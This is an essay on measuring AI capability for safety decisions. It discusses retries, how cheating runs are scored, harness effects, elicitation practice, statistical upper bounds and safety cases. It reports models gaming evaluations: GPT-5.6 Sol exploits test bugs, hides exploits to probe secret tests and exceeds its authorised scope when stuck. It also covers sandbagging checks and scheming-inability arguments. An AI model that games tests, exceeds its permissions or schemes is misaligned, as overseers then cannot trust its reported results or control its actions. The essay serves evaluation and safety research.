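Both methods give zero when every run fails, however large k is. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that the usual standard error is then zero as well, even though the true chance of success may be higher. A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt would fail 20 times in a row about 36% of the time, but an attacker using it for 100 independent attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once.

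Retries can also decide whether a model crosses a safety threshold. Suppose Model K's odds of success halve each time the task length doubles, giving it an 80% chance at 1 hour, 50% at 4 hours and 33% at 8 hours. If attempts are independent and the user can spot a success, two attempts raise its 50% horizon from 4 hours to nearly 10, and ten attempts raise it to 56 hours. If the model instead always solves some tasks and never solves others, the horizon stays at 4 hours. The regulator must therefore specify how many attempts the 6-hour threshold assumes. Comparing a ten-attempt horizon with a threshold meant for single attempts would trigger safeguards unnecessarily.

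### When the model cheats

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much the scoring of shortcuts can matter. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. It normally counts such runs as failures.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
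| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

METR distrusted all three figures mainly because the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. Leaving out the cheating runs also removed all the data on several long tasks that would have been most informative about the model's limits. The highest figure is far outside the range the tasks can measure. METR regards anything above 16 hours as unreliable, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* notes that only five of the 228 tasks are that long. METR also thinks the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so another tester might have found a different rate.

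Suppose Model L makes ten attempts at 6-hour tasks. It succeeds without cheating in three, fails without cheating in three and cheats in the other four. Its success rate is 30% if the testers count the cheating runs as failures, 50% if they leave them out and 70% if they count them as successes. Its 50% horizon could therefore be below, at or above the regulator's threshold. Counting the cheating runs as failures assumes that the model could not have done any of those tasks without cheating, which may be too harsh. Leaving them out assumes that it would have succeeded at the same rate as in the other runs, which is probably too generous if models cheat most when they are stuck.

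A forecaster should usually count cheating as failure, because METR scored earlier models that way and a trend needs consistent scoring. But a change in how often models cheat could still distort the trend. OpenAI reports, in its launch post for GPT-6 Astra, a new internal test of whether models exceed their authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. If Astra also cheats less on METR's tasks, its measured horizon could rise simply because it makes honest attempts where Sol cheated.

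The manager should count cheating as failure too, and perhaps as something worse, because an obvious failure is easier to fix than a plausible result that someone has to investigate. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports, from OpenAI's safety documentation, that in about 1 in 400 coding tasks drawn from OpenAI employees' work, GPT-5.6 Sol did something a reasonable user would strongly object to. At that rate, a firm that gave it 400 similar tasks would have about a 63% chance of at least one such incident.

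For a safety reviewer, a shortcut should count as a success if it would work outside the test. Finding a hidden answer doesn't help a model carry out original research, because nobody has written the answer down yet. A reviewer worried about automated AI research should therefore count a run that relied on a hidden answer as a failure. But a model that finds a flaw in the surrounding software may have shown the skill it would need to attack a network or escape human control.

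Even then, the reviewer should credit the model with the exploit, not with the task it avoided. If a model skips a 20-hour task by exploiting a bug that a skilled person could find in 30 minutes, it has shown that it can do a 30-minute hacking task. Counting the run as a success at a 20-hour task confuses the two, which is one reason the figure of more than 270 hours is hard to interpret.

METR's highest figure would not give a cautious reviewer an upper-bound estimate, because METR states no probability that the true capability exceeds it. The figure is a central estimate under one scoring rule, extended far beyond the tasks that METR could test. It is probably much too high as a measure of honest work, yet it does not account for better harnesses or repeated attempts. METR based its own judgement of the danger on benchmark results that OpenAI shared and on the long-run trend, concluding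 that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research.

### The same model in two harnesses

GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's memory features, also measure different things. Only the lower score is comparable with other models' scores in the standard harness, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, and by that comparison Astra was a very large improvement. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% and so credited the model with gains that came partly from the harness.

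The higher score doesn't show that Astra is better than its competitors either. TNW reports that Nvidia built a harness that took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level. A fair comparison of complete systems would give each model a harness suited to it.

Astra can score 99.9% on these games with features available to any developer. The safety reviewer should start from this score, because attackers have no reason to choose the weaker setup, which was also more expensive. ARC Prize spent about $19,000 on the run that scored 99.9% and $26,000 on the one that scored 62.7%. A firm planning to use the same memory features should prefer the higher score too, though success at puzzle games is weak evidence of how well Astra would do the firm's own work.

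The two headline scores also came from different reasoning settings. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 98.6% in the other. Across settings, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% in the other. Choosing the best of several results after seeing them biases an estimate upwards, but that can explain very little of a gap this large.

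ARC-AGI-3 also has a stricter measure of success than finishing the game, because the score depends on how many actions the model takes compared with people. At the maximum setting with OpenAI's memory features, Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Neither score establishes general intelligence. ARC Prize says the games have fixed rules and goals and lack the open-endedness of the real world.

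### A 50% or an 80% time horizon

A 50% time horizon suits a forecaster who wants to compare models, and it can be useful to a reviewer when an attacker could try again after a failure. An 80% horizon, which is much shorter, is better for someone who can't easily retry. In *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) noted that GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon was 25 minutes.

An 80% success rate is still low for unsupervised work. If attempts are independent, Model K would complete three 1-hour tasks in a row only about half the time. Many managers would want a 99% horizon, but METR doesn't publish one because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could greatly change the result. A firm that needs this level of reliability has to test the model on its own work.

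The 80% horizon also depends partly on how well the model does on tasks much too hard for it. METR fits a curve with only two parameters, position and slope, so results on long tasks affect the whole curve. In its January note, METR warns that a model can improve on hard tasks and get a lower 80% horizon.

Suppose testers give Model K equal numbers of 1-hour, 4-hour and 16-hour tasks, and it succeeds on 80%, 50% and 20% of them. An update raises its success rate on the 16-hour tasks to 33% and changes nothing else. The fitted curve becomes flatter, so the 50% horizon rises from 4 hours to 5.3, but the 80% horizon falls from 1 hour to 49 minutes. A manager who looked only at the 80% horizon would wrongly conclude that the model had become less reliable. The observed success rate on tasks of the relevant length is a better guide, if there are enough such tasks.

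METR's human timings leave out failed attempts, which also affects the estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for these attempts raised models' horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so this choice matters more for comparing a model with a fixed threshold than for forecasting.

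### Work that a program cannot mark

Several measurements from late 2026 use a person's judgement of real or open-ended work to decide what counts as a success. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes such tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff did not judge any of the results useful.

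OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's coding agents complete real research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents therefore failed more than half the time on tasks well below the 11.3 hours that METR measured for GPT-5.6 Sol, even when METR counted cheating as failure. Success also varied widely by kind of work, from 79% at monitoring training runs to 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

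In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam argues from such data that time-horizon charts badly mislead people about current capabilities. Naam has a good case if readers use the charts to decide what they can delegate. But low success rates on a company's internal work are weak evidence that a model is safe, because an attacker may need only one success and can often recognise it.

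For example, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested GPT-6.2 Astra and five other models on tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the standard expected of an employee. But GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the UK's simulated company network every time it tried.

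## Producing an upper-bound estimate for a safety decision

When a reviewer's concern is an attacker with good tools and many attempts, the reviewer needs to know the most that such a person could plausibly get out of a model. Testers therefore have to try hard to make the model succeed at tasks they hope are beyond it, and then allow for methods they didn't find. In order, they should:

1. Name the most capable actor who could realistically use the model, with that actor's skills, money and access.
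2. Remove the model's refusals.
3. Give it the best tools, harness and fine-tuning that the actor could obtain.
4. Repair failures that are easy to fix.
5. Add a safety margin for undiscovered methods and later improvement.
6. State the assumptions behind the bound and what evidence would overturn it.

Most of these steps go back to the elicitation guidelines that METR published in 2024, which later work has extended.

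### Matching the most capable actor

The actor to assume in the estimate depends on who can access the model. If a company keeps the weights secure, the actor might be a determined customer with clever prompts. If the weights are public or could be stolen, the actor can also fine-tune the model. In its guidelines, METR argues against testing even a secure model exactly as it stands, because many users will try many approaches once the model is widely available.

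*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that malicious actors differ in elicitation skill, subject knowledge and computing resources. It cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would have. Testers who underestimate these actors may in effect be testing a much weaker model.

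Barnett and Thiergart argue that when the risk is misuse, testers have to be better than attackers at finding dangerous capabilities. Testers can have advantages, such as a version of the model without safety training, but they lose these advantages if the weights leak, and they may not match the resources of a state. The problem is harder when the risk is a misaligned AI system acting on its own, because the model might use abilities that no human tester drew out.

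Refusals are the easiest obstacle to remove, since a small amount of fine-tuning is usually enough. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends testing models before and after developers add safeguards, since the first result helps with planning for the worst case and the second shows whether the safeguards work. Only the first result belongs in an upper bound on capability, because a low score from a model that refuses to answer reflects its safeguards rather than its ability.

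METR's guidelines say that a model should have at least a command line, the ability to reason step by step and a way to manage long tasks. Testers who have several versions of the model or harness should use the one that scores highest. The protocol METR published alongside the guidelines sets the computing budget for a task at no less than twice the cost of paying a person to do it. AISI has since added standard scientific practices, including baselines, pilot studies and a rule that researchers report methods that failed as well as those that worked.

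### Which failures to repair

METR's guidelines divide the remaining failures into three kinds, according to how testers should treat them.

A failure is spurious if it has an easy fix that works on nearly every task. For example, the model might leave part of the work for a human, or treat a hard task as if it must contain a mistake. An attentive person who doesn't know the subject could usually spot the problem, and the same problem tends to recur. Testers should fix all such failures, even those that first appear in the final test. They can rerun the task, patch the error and continue, or count the run as a success.

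A real failure, such as the model losing track of information from earlier in a long task, has no obvious fix. Testers should try hard to fix such failures on practice tasks but count any that occur in the final test.

METR calls the third kind a trade-off, because fixing the failure on one task may hurt performance on others. An agent might check every step so carefully that it runs out of budget, but telling it to hurry could cause careless mistakes on other tasks. Testers can either patch these failures wherever they appear, or work on them during practice and accept those that remain.

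Testers can stop practising once they have fixed every spurious failure and dealt with either all the other major causes of failure or, if new ones keep appearing, the five most important. A third party can then read the transcripts of the final test and check that each failure was one the rules allow to stand.

The rules deliberately favour higher scores. Testers may choose which runs to repeat, but if their choices lower the score significantly, METR takes this as a sign of gaming. Testers should discard a surprisingly good result as memorised only if they have specific evidence, such as long verbatim quotations from a published solution.

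Testers can check their elicitation procedure on a password-locked model, a model trained to act less capable than it is until it sees a password. Good elicitation should recover the full ability without the password. *The Elicitation Game* uses such models to compare elicitation techniques. It also notes that people have sometimes found hidden capabilities in real models long after release.

At the end, METR asks testers to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. It does not ask them to rule one out, because another team might try 100 strategies and find one that works within a week. This limit is reasonable, but far more than 100 people will try strategies on a widely available model, so the reviewer still needs a safety margin.

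### OpenAI's worst-case version of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in 2025, it made an unusually deliberate attempt to estimate an upper bound on what the model could do. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an adversary with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, relevant data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This adversary could not build a comparable model from scratch but could train gpt-oss a good deal further.

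The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing. They trained one version to do better at biology with the help of a web browser, and another to solve problems from hacking competitions, keeping the professional-level hacking problems for the final test. They mainly compared these versions with o3, an earlier OpenAI model that the company had judged below "High", its threshold for capabilities that significantly increase the risk of severe harm.

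In biology, the extra training made a large difference. The released model scored zero on one set of questions because it refused to answer them, while the trained version beat the expert baseline. The trained version still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. In OpenAI's tests, it scored one point higher than o3 on one benchmark and lower on the rest. In tests with the non-profit SecureBio, it was about as good as o3 on average.

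In cybersecurity, the training hardly helped. Scores on the professional problems rose slightly, but within the margin of error. In simulated networks, the model never succeeded without hints. Several other elicitation methods added no more than four percentage points. The researchers estimated by extrapolation that the model would need 367 attempts per problem to have a 75% chance of solving the professional ones. That many attempts might be practical for an attacker searching public code for weaknesses, but less so for one trying to go unnoticed on a live system.

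According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the model did not reach High in either field, and OpenAI released it.

The cybersecurity conclusion is the safer of the two, because a model that never gets through a simulated network is far from High capability. In biology, the fine-tuned model was close to o3, and OpenAI was already treating a newer system, ChatGPT Agent, as High, so even a fairly small elicitation gap could have changed the conclusion. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they might not have reached the model's maximum capability, since their training sets were small and their harnesses simple. They also did not try restoring the biology data that OpenAI had filtered out of the model's original training.

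Some of the hacking failures also look fixable. The model gave up too soon, misunderstood the time limits on its tools and made formatting errors in its commands. Under METR's guidelines, several of these would count as spurious. Wallace and colleagues attribute them to limits in the model's general ability as an agent, which extensive training before release was already meant to improve. They may be right, but patching the failures by hand and rerunning the tasks would have been a stronger test.

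In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) regard failure after training on worked examples as better evidence of inability than failure after trial-and-error training, which can only reinforce successes that the model happens to find. OpenAI relied mainly on trial and error, though it also tried worked examples for hacking, which didn't help.

### What a string of failures can show

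A model may also fail a set of runs by bad luck. If it succeeds with probability p in each independent run, the chance that it fails all n runs is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5%, which is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

A model with a success rate above the limit would have succeeded at least once in more than 95% of such tests. For small probabilities, the limit is roughly 3/n. The table also shows the chance that an attacker would succeed at least once in ten independent attempts if the success rate were at the limit.

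| Runs, all failures | 95% upper limit on success per run | Chance of a success in ten attempts at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 78% |
| 59 | 5% | 40% |
| 299 | 1% | 10% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 1% |

Twenty failures are therefore weak evidence about whether a persistent attacker would succeed. Running one task 20 times puts an upper limit on the success rate at that task, whereas running 20 tasks once each only limits the average rate across similar tasks. In the second case, the model could still solve 14% of such tasks every time.

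Under METR's protocol, if a decision requires 95% confidence that the model is below a threshold, and the 95% interval still includes the threshold, testers should either run every task again or treat the model as above it. They also need to correct for early stopping, because checking after every round and stopping at the first reassuring result gives them several chances to get one by luck.

None of this protects against poor elicitation, because the formula assumes the attacker's runs will be like the testers'. If a bug cuts off the instructions, 299 failures show only that the model rarely succeeds without its instructions. More runs of GPT-4 Turbo's original hacking test would have made its 5% score more precise, but no closer to the 71% it reached with Naptime.

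### How large the margin should be

The distribution for Model L, with a median of 3 hours and a standard deviation of 0.4 in natural logarithms, describes the model's horizon only under the test conditions. Suppose the testers think better elicitation would multiply the horizon by about 1.3. They describe this factor with another log-normal distribution, with a median of 1.3 and a standard deviation of 0.3 in logarithms.

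If the two uncertainties are independent, the medians multiply and the variances of the logarithms add. The new median is 3 × 1.3 = 3.9 hours, and the new standard deviation of the logarithm is √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5.

| Model L | Test conditions only | With the elicitation factor |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 3.0 hours | 3.9 hours |
| 95th percentile | 5.8 hours | 8.9 hours |
| Chance of exceeding 6 hours | 4% | 19% |
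| Cost ratio at which the decision flips | 23 | 4 |

A regulator who thinks a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm would have let the model pass before, but should now require safeguards. Most of the change comes from the higher median. Even if the testers were certain the factor was exactly 1.3, the chance of exceeding 6 hours would be 14%.

The log-normal factor falls below 1 about a fifth of the time, which would mean that better elicitation made the model worse. Replacing those values with 1 changes the final probability by less than a percentage point. The upper tail is a bigger problem, because the distribution gives less than a 1-in-300 chance that better elicitation would triple the horizon. Yet two changes of setting nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, and Naptime raised GPT-4 Turbo's success rate fourteenfold. Test scores don't convert directly into time horizons,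 but these cases suggest giving large gains more probability. If the testers gave a 5% chance to a discovery that triples Model L's measured horizon, and kept their original distribution for the other 95%, the chance of exceeding 6 hours would be 23%.

The best evidence for the size of the factor would be a record of how much second teams manage to improve on finished evaluations. METR's guidelines recommend such checks as a test of the first team's declaration. A developer that ran them regularly would learn how much its testers tend to miss.

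A model may also improve after the test. In METR's protocol, this part of the margin depends on the action under consideration. A developer should allow for what others could add by fine-tuning before it publishes weights, and for a larger model's capabilities before it trains one. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes the usual practice of setting a safety buffer either in months or in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. A six-month buffer multiplies a time-horizon estimate by 1.8 if time horizons double every seven months, and by 2.8 if they double every four months. Testers who include such a buffer should say so, or the regulator may add it again.

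The buffer also has to cover the delay before tests reveal that a model has crossed a threshold. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model this delay. They arrange tests in order of the danger each can reveal and take the highest level that the model passes as the estimate. There are no false positives in their model, so the estimate can only be too low, and its error depends on the tests' sensitivity. If the sensitivity is a constant k and the true level is Y, the probability that the estimate is no higher than y is

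exp(−k(Y − y)).

On average, the estimate soon settles at 1/k below the truth. In one of their examples, danger runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5, and models advance by one level per period. When the tests' sensitivity, k, is 2, they detect the crossing half a period late on average. When k is 0.5, they detect it about one and a half periods late, and there is an 8% chance that they never do. If k drops to 0.1 above level 6 because nobody has built the harder tests, that chance rises to 40%. Even the tests that start with a k of 2 would then miss the crossing about 10% of the time.

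The same formula gives a safety margin. The shortfall exceeds 3/k only about 5% of the time, so adding 3/k to the highest level the model passed gives a 95% upper bound. The margin is 1.5 levels when k is 2, but 6 levels, more than half the scale, when k is 0.5. Bova and colleagues admit that sensitivity will usually be hard to estimate accurately, so these numbers are only illustrations. Still, a model could fail every hard test and need a large margin if there are few such tests.

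### METR's projection for OpenAI

METR applied much of this when it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. It wanted to know whether any model OpenAI might build in the following six months could speed up AI research more than tenfold, or survive and copy itself outside human control. It therefore needed an upper bound on future models as well as on the one it tested.

METR began by checking whether its estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes could be far too low.

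| Change to the analysis | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| None | 2 hours 42 minutes |
| Leave out seven faulty tasks | 3 hours 28 minutes |
| Count cheating runs as successes | About 3 hours 50 minutes |
| Make both changes | About 5 hours 15 minutes |
| Use OpenAI's Codex harness on similar tasks | Under 1 hour |

An automated monitor examined 385 runs for cheating and flagged 27, of which human reviewers confirmed 14. METR also looked for signs that the model was underperforming on purpose. It found none in 81 transcripts of the model's reasoning, but acknowledged that it might not see direct evidence even if the model were doing so.

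METR made the projection with a bootstrap, which builds many data sets by drawing from the real one with repeats allowed, and recalculates the answer for each. This gave a range of plausible pairs, each with a growth rate for OpenAI's models and a horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR then dated the model 60 days earlier than its release, because OpenAI might already have had something equally capable in internal use. The earlier date leaves more time for growth, which raises the projection by about 20% if horizons double every seven months and about 40% if they double every four. METR extended each pair forward and took the 97.5th percentile for each future date. The result for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes, five times the measured horizon.

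The 97.5th percentile suits a decision in which a miss is 39 times as bad as a false alarm, according to the quantile rule. But it covers only the uncertainty inside the calculation. METR thought most reasonable extrapolations of the trend would stay below 20 hours, so it used 20 hours as its ceiling. It judged that even a model with a 20-hour horizon would not be capable enough to pose either danger. Such a model would fail about half the time at jobs such as rebuilding a Flash video game by playing it, and METR expected the model's 80% horizon to be about a quarter as long. The model would probably perform even worse on real work.

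METR's own sensitivity checks make the 20-hour ceiling look less secure. Scaling the projection in proportion to those checks raises it to about 17 hours if the faulty tasks are left out, and to about 26 if the cheating runs are also counted as successes. METR had good reason not to count those runs, and it warned that looking for faulty tasks only among the failures biases the result upwards. But the 97.5th percentile doesn't account for uncertainty about scoring, which could by itself take the projection past the ceiling.

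The bound also depended on what OpenAI told METR. OpenAI said that it had not suppressed the relevant capabilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR assumed these statements were true without verifying them. It had chosen the 60-day shift before OpenAI told it anything on the subject, but its confidence in the 20-hour ceiling depended partly on confidential information that outside readers cannot check. The projection also assumed no exceptional breakthrough in algorithms and no unusually large increase in computing power.

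METR was open about all of this, and publishing the assurances improved on its 2024 guidelines, which ask testers to vouch for their work but do not give the developer a list of questions to answer. The conditions were still far from ideal. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the report, although METR says it changed no conclusions as a result of the review. On 12 November, OpenAI told METR that a bug might have affected the version it was testing. METR collected new results and shared a preliminary report two days later.

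### How the projection turned out

METR could hardly have checked the projection with the tasks it was using. According to its *Progress Report* (2025), most of them took people 8 hours or less, and leading models could already do many of them. To find the longest horizon the suite could measure, METR imagined an agent that did as well on each task as any real agent had done. This composite agent had a horizon of about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks.

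In January 2026 METR changed to a new task suite. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, reports that the update added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. According to METR (2026), only 5 of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more had been timed with people, and the lengths of the rest were estimates. The trend was also somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks, so a horizon from the new suite is not directly comparable with a projection from the old one.

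METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is the best comparison for the projection. If OpenAI has its models about 60 days before outsiders see them, as the projection allowed, a model that METR tested in June could have existed inside the company in April. With cheating runs counted as failures, GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was 11.3 hours, below the projected 13 hours 25 minutes. The gap is probably wider after correcting for the new task suite. If removing flawed tasks had the same effect as leaving out the seven faulty ones in November, the projection would be about 17 hours on the new scale.

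The upper bound was more useful here than a central estimate would have been. A simple extrapolation from 2 hours 42 minutes over about seven months gives 5.4 hours if horizons double every seven months and 9.1 hours if they double every four. With the same correction for the new suite, these become 6.9 and 11.7 hours. OpenAI's progress was close to the faster trend, so a reviewer who relied on the slower one would have expected a much weaker model.

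This only modestly supports METR's method. The 11.3-hour figure is uncertain, and leaving out the cheating runs would put GPT-5.6 Sol far above the ceiling. OpenAI may also have had stronger models that METR never tested. And one success is weak evidence that the bound holds 97.5% of the time, since a method that was right only 80% of the time would usually pass the same check.

### Whether tests can support an upper bound at all

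Barnett and Thiergart think there is a more basic problem than the size of the margin, because a safety buffer works only if warning signs appear well before the dangerous capability. The gap might be smaller than expected, or a single improvement in training or elicitation might produce both at once. They also point out that a model that narrowly fails every part of a dangerous task might learn what it lacks from material it reads during use.

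Clymer and colleagues are more optimistic about what they call an inability argument, which claims that a model could not cause a catastrophe even without restrictions. They break it into five claims:

- A model that fails the test tasks could not carry out the harmful plans that the tasks represent.
- The model fails them even after fine-tuning.
- Fine-tuning reliably brings out the relevant abilities.
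- The model will remain incapable for as long as it is in use.
- The testers are about as good as attackers, and as the model itself, at thinking of harmful plans.

They concede that the assumptions behind the third claim are poorly understood and that testers will probably not find the best harness. To compensate, they propose showing a large margin. If a model fails even at much easier versions of a task, an undiscovered method would have to be extraordinarily good to make the model dangerous. For example, GPT-2, a language model from 2019, is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, even though nobody can rule out future improvements to it.

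This reply seems right for weak models, so the dispute is partly about how close a model is to the threshold. On the distribution above, there is about an 8% chance that better elicitation would double Model L's horizon, which would raise its median from 3 hours to the 6-hour threshold. A model with a 10-minute horizon would have to improve 36-fold to reach it. Barnett and Thiergart's objection is therefore much stronger for Model L than for the weaker model. Clymer and colleagues themselves expect inability arguments to stop working as AI improves, because a system that could automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably have some dangerous capabilities. In cybersecurity, these arguments may already have stopped working for the strongest models, as GPT-6.2 Astra's success against the UK's simulated company network suggests.

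Setting out the assumptions also lets outsiders look for the weak ones. Google DeepMind published an argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. DeepMind claimed that to do this a model would need both situational awareness and the stealth of the most skilled humans, and that Gemini did not have both. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six people spent about four person-months examining the argument.

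Some of the reviewers' strongest objections were unrelated to test scores. They pointed to the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, when one faulty update crashed 8.5 million computers, and to Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $460 million in 2012 after a software error sent out millions of orders in 45 minutes. Both were accidents, so they are imperfect evidence about a scheming AI, but they show that a single change can get past ordinary oversight and cause enormous damage without any stealth. DeepMind had also not defined "severe harm", or said whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. Better elicitation would not fix any of these problems. Even a correct upper bound on stealth is not enough to establish that a model is safe if the model can do the harm without stealth.

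The reviewers add that developers are trying to improve some of the abilities that models are said to lack in such cases. They recommend that the case specify how long it remains valid and what observed behaviour would invalidate it. For Model L, the testers could say that their 95% upper bound of 8.9 hours applies to the current weights and to users who cannot fine-tune them. The bound would lapse if the developer trained the model further, if someone stole the weights, or if another team more than doubled the measured horizon. The testers had given that last event only about an 8% chance, so if it happened, they would also have reason to use a wider margin for the next model.

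## Producing an unbiased estimate for science and forecasting

The 8.9 hours that a cautious regulator might use for Model L would mislead a forecaster. That figure includes an allowance for methods nobody has found yet and is then set at the 95th percentile, so it is far above what the model usually achieves. The size of the allowance may also differ between models. If testers became more cautious over the years, a trend built from their upper bounds would show progress speeding up even if its actual pace had not changed.

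A forecaster needs estimates that are not systematically too high or too low. Testers should decide exactly what they are measuring before they run anything, and draw tasks from a population they can describe. They should tune the set-up on one group of tasks and measure on another, check successes as carefully as failures, and report error bars that account for correlation between related tasks. Most of the biases these steps guard against push the estimate in a predictable direction.

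| What goes wrong | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|
| The model has memorised some of the answers | Too high |
| A task has no solution, or its marking program rejects correct ones | Too low |
| A marking program accepts wrong solutions | Too high |
| Testers recheck only the failed runs | Too high |
| Testers report the best of several set-ups | Too high |
| Testers use only tasks that a program can mark | Usually too high for messier work |

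### Fixing the quantity and sampling the tasks

An estimate can be unbiased only for a particular estimand, the exact quantity being estimated. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a good example. AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, would succeed 80% of the time at cybersecurity tasks that take experts 16 minutes. The estimate applies to AISI's set-up, with 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per task, and to tasks like those in its suite. Testers who settle these details only after seeing the results may choose the version that gives the answer they expected.

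The last condition is the hardest to meet because testers rarely choose tasks at random. They use tasks they can build, run in isolation and mark automatically, which Naam argues biases benchmarks towards clear-cut problems. He compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data from inside two AI companies. Agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusted the OpenAI figure for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. The extrapolated horizons were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

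Part of this gap comes from comparing different quantities. METR times skilled people who are new to the code, and Naam notes that a specialist might be up to ten times faster, so the same job counts as shorter when a company's own specialists are the baseline. Even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four unexplained. The long horizons are also weaker evidence than a direct test would be, because they were converted from another capability index using a rule of thumb.

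If testers know how their tasks differ from the work they care about, they can correct for the difference. Suppose Model L succeeds at 80% of tidy tasks and 30% of messy ones. It would score 65% on a suite with 70% tidy tasks, but a firm whose work is 70% messy should expect 45%. Testers can calculate the 45% by reweighting the results of the same runs, provided the suite includes enough messy tasks to measure the success rate on them.

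The mix of tasks also has to stay the same over time. OpenAI's rising success rates on real research tasks are based only on the tasks its researchers chose to delegate. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) relays OpenAI's warning that staff may have changed what they delegate as the models improved. The rise understates the improvement if they began delegating harder work, and overstates it if they learned to avoid tasks that agents do badly.

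### Checking successes as well as failures

Memorised answers inflate a score. If a model has memorised the solutions to 10% of the tasks and solves half of the rest, it scores 55%. The best protection is to write new tasks after the model's training has ended and keep them off the internet.

Marking errors can raise or lower a score. Suppose Model L attempts 200 tasks and solves 100. The marking program rejects 10 of the good solutions and accepts 10 bad ones, so the score of 50% is correct only because the errors cancel out. Testers who then recheck only the failures will restore the 10 good solutions and report 55%, a worse estimate even though they corrected half of the errors. If checking every run would take too long, they can check a random sample of the passes and a random sample of the failures, and scale up the number of errors they find in each.

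METR designed its elicitation guidelines to favour higher scores, which suits an upper bound. An unbiased estimate needs a rule, written before the final test, that treats undeserved passes and undeserved failures alike. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it found that the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's secret tests. Reviewers who read only failed runs would miss this kind of exploit whenever it led to a pass.

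A marking program may also apply a lower standard than people would. The software blog emptysqua.re describes a METR follow-up on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real programming problems, which found that the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the code changes that passed the automated tests. If that proportion held generally, a score of 60% would mean about 30% of the changes were acceptable at the first attempt. Human contributors often need a second attempt too, so first-attempt acceptance is a stricter measure than how often the model could eventually produce acceptable code.

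Flaws in a test environment can be harder to correct than marking errors. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into its simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI called the results a conservative estimate (one that is probably too low) and "a floor, not a ceiling". Better harnesses, larger budgets or human help might well improve the results.

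But Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first compromising the outer machines. AISI had also switched off a Windows security feature that worked badly in the simulation. The results are therefore a lower bound for the network as it ran, and the network AISI meant to build might have been harder. A forecaster can't assume that these influences cancel out. AISI would have to fix the router and run the test again to find out.

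### Reporting the best of several set-ups

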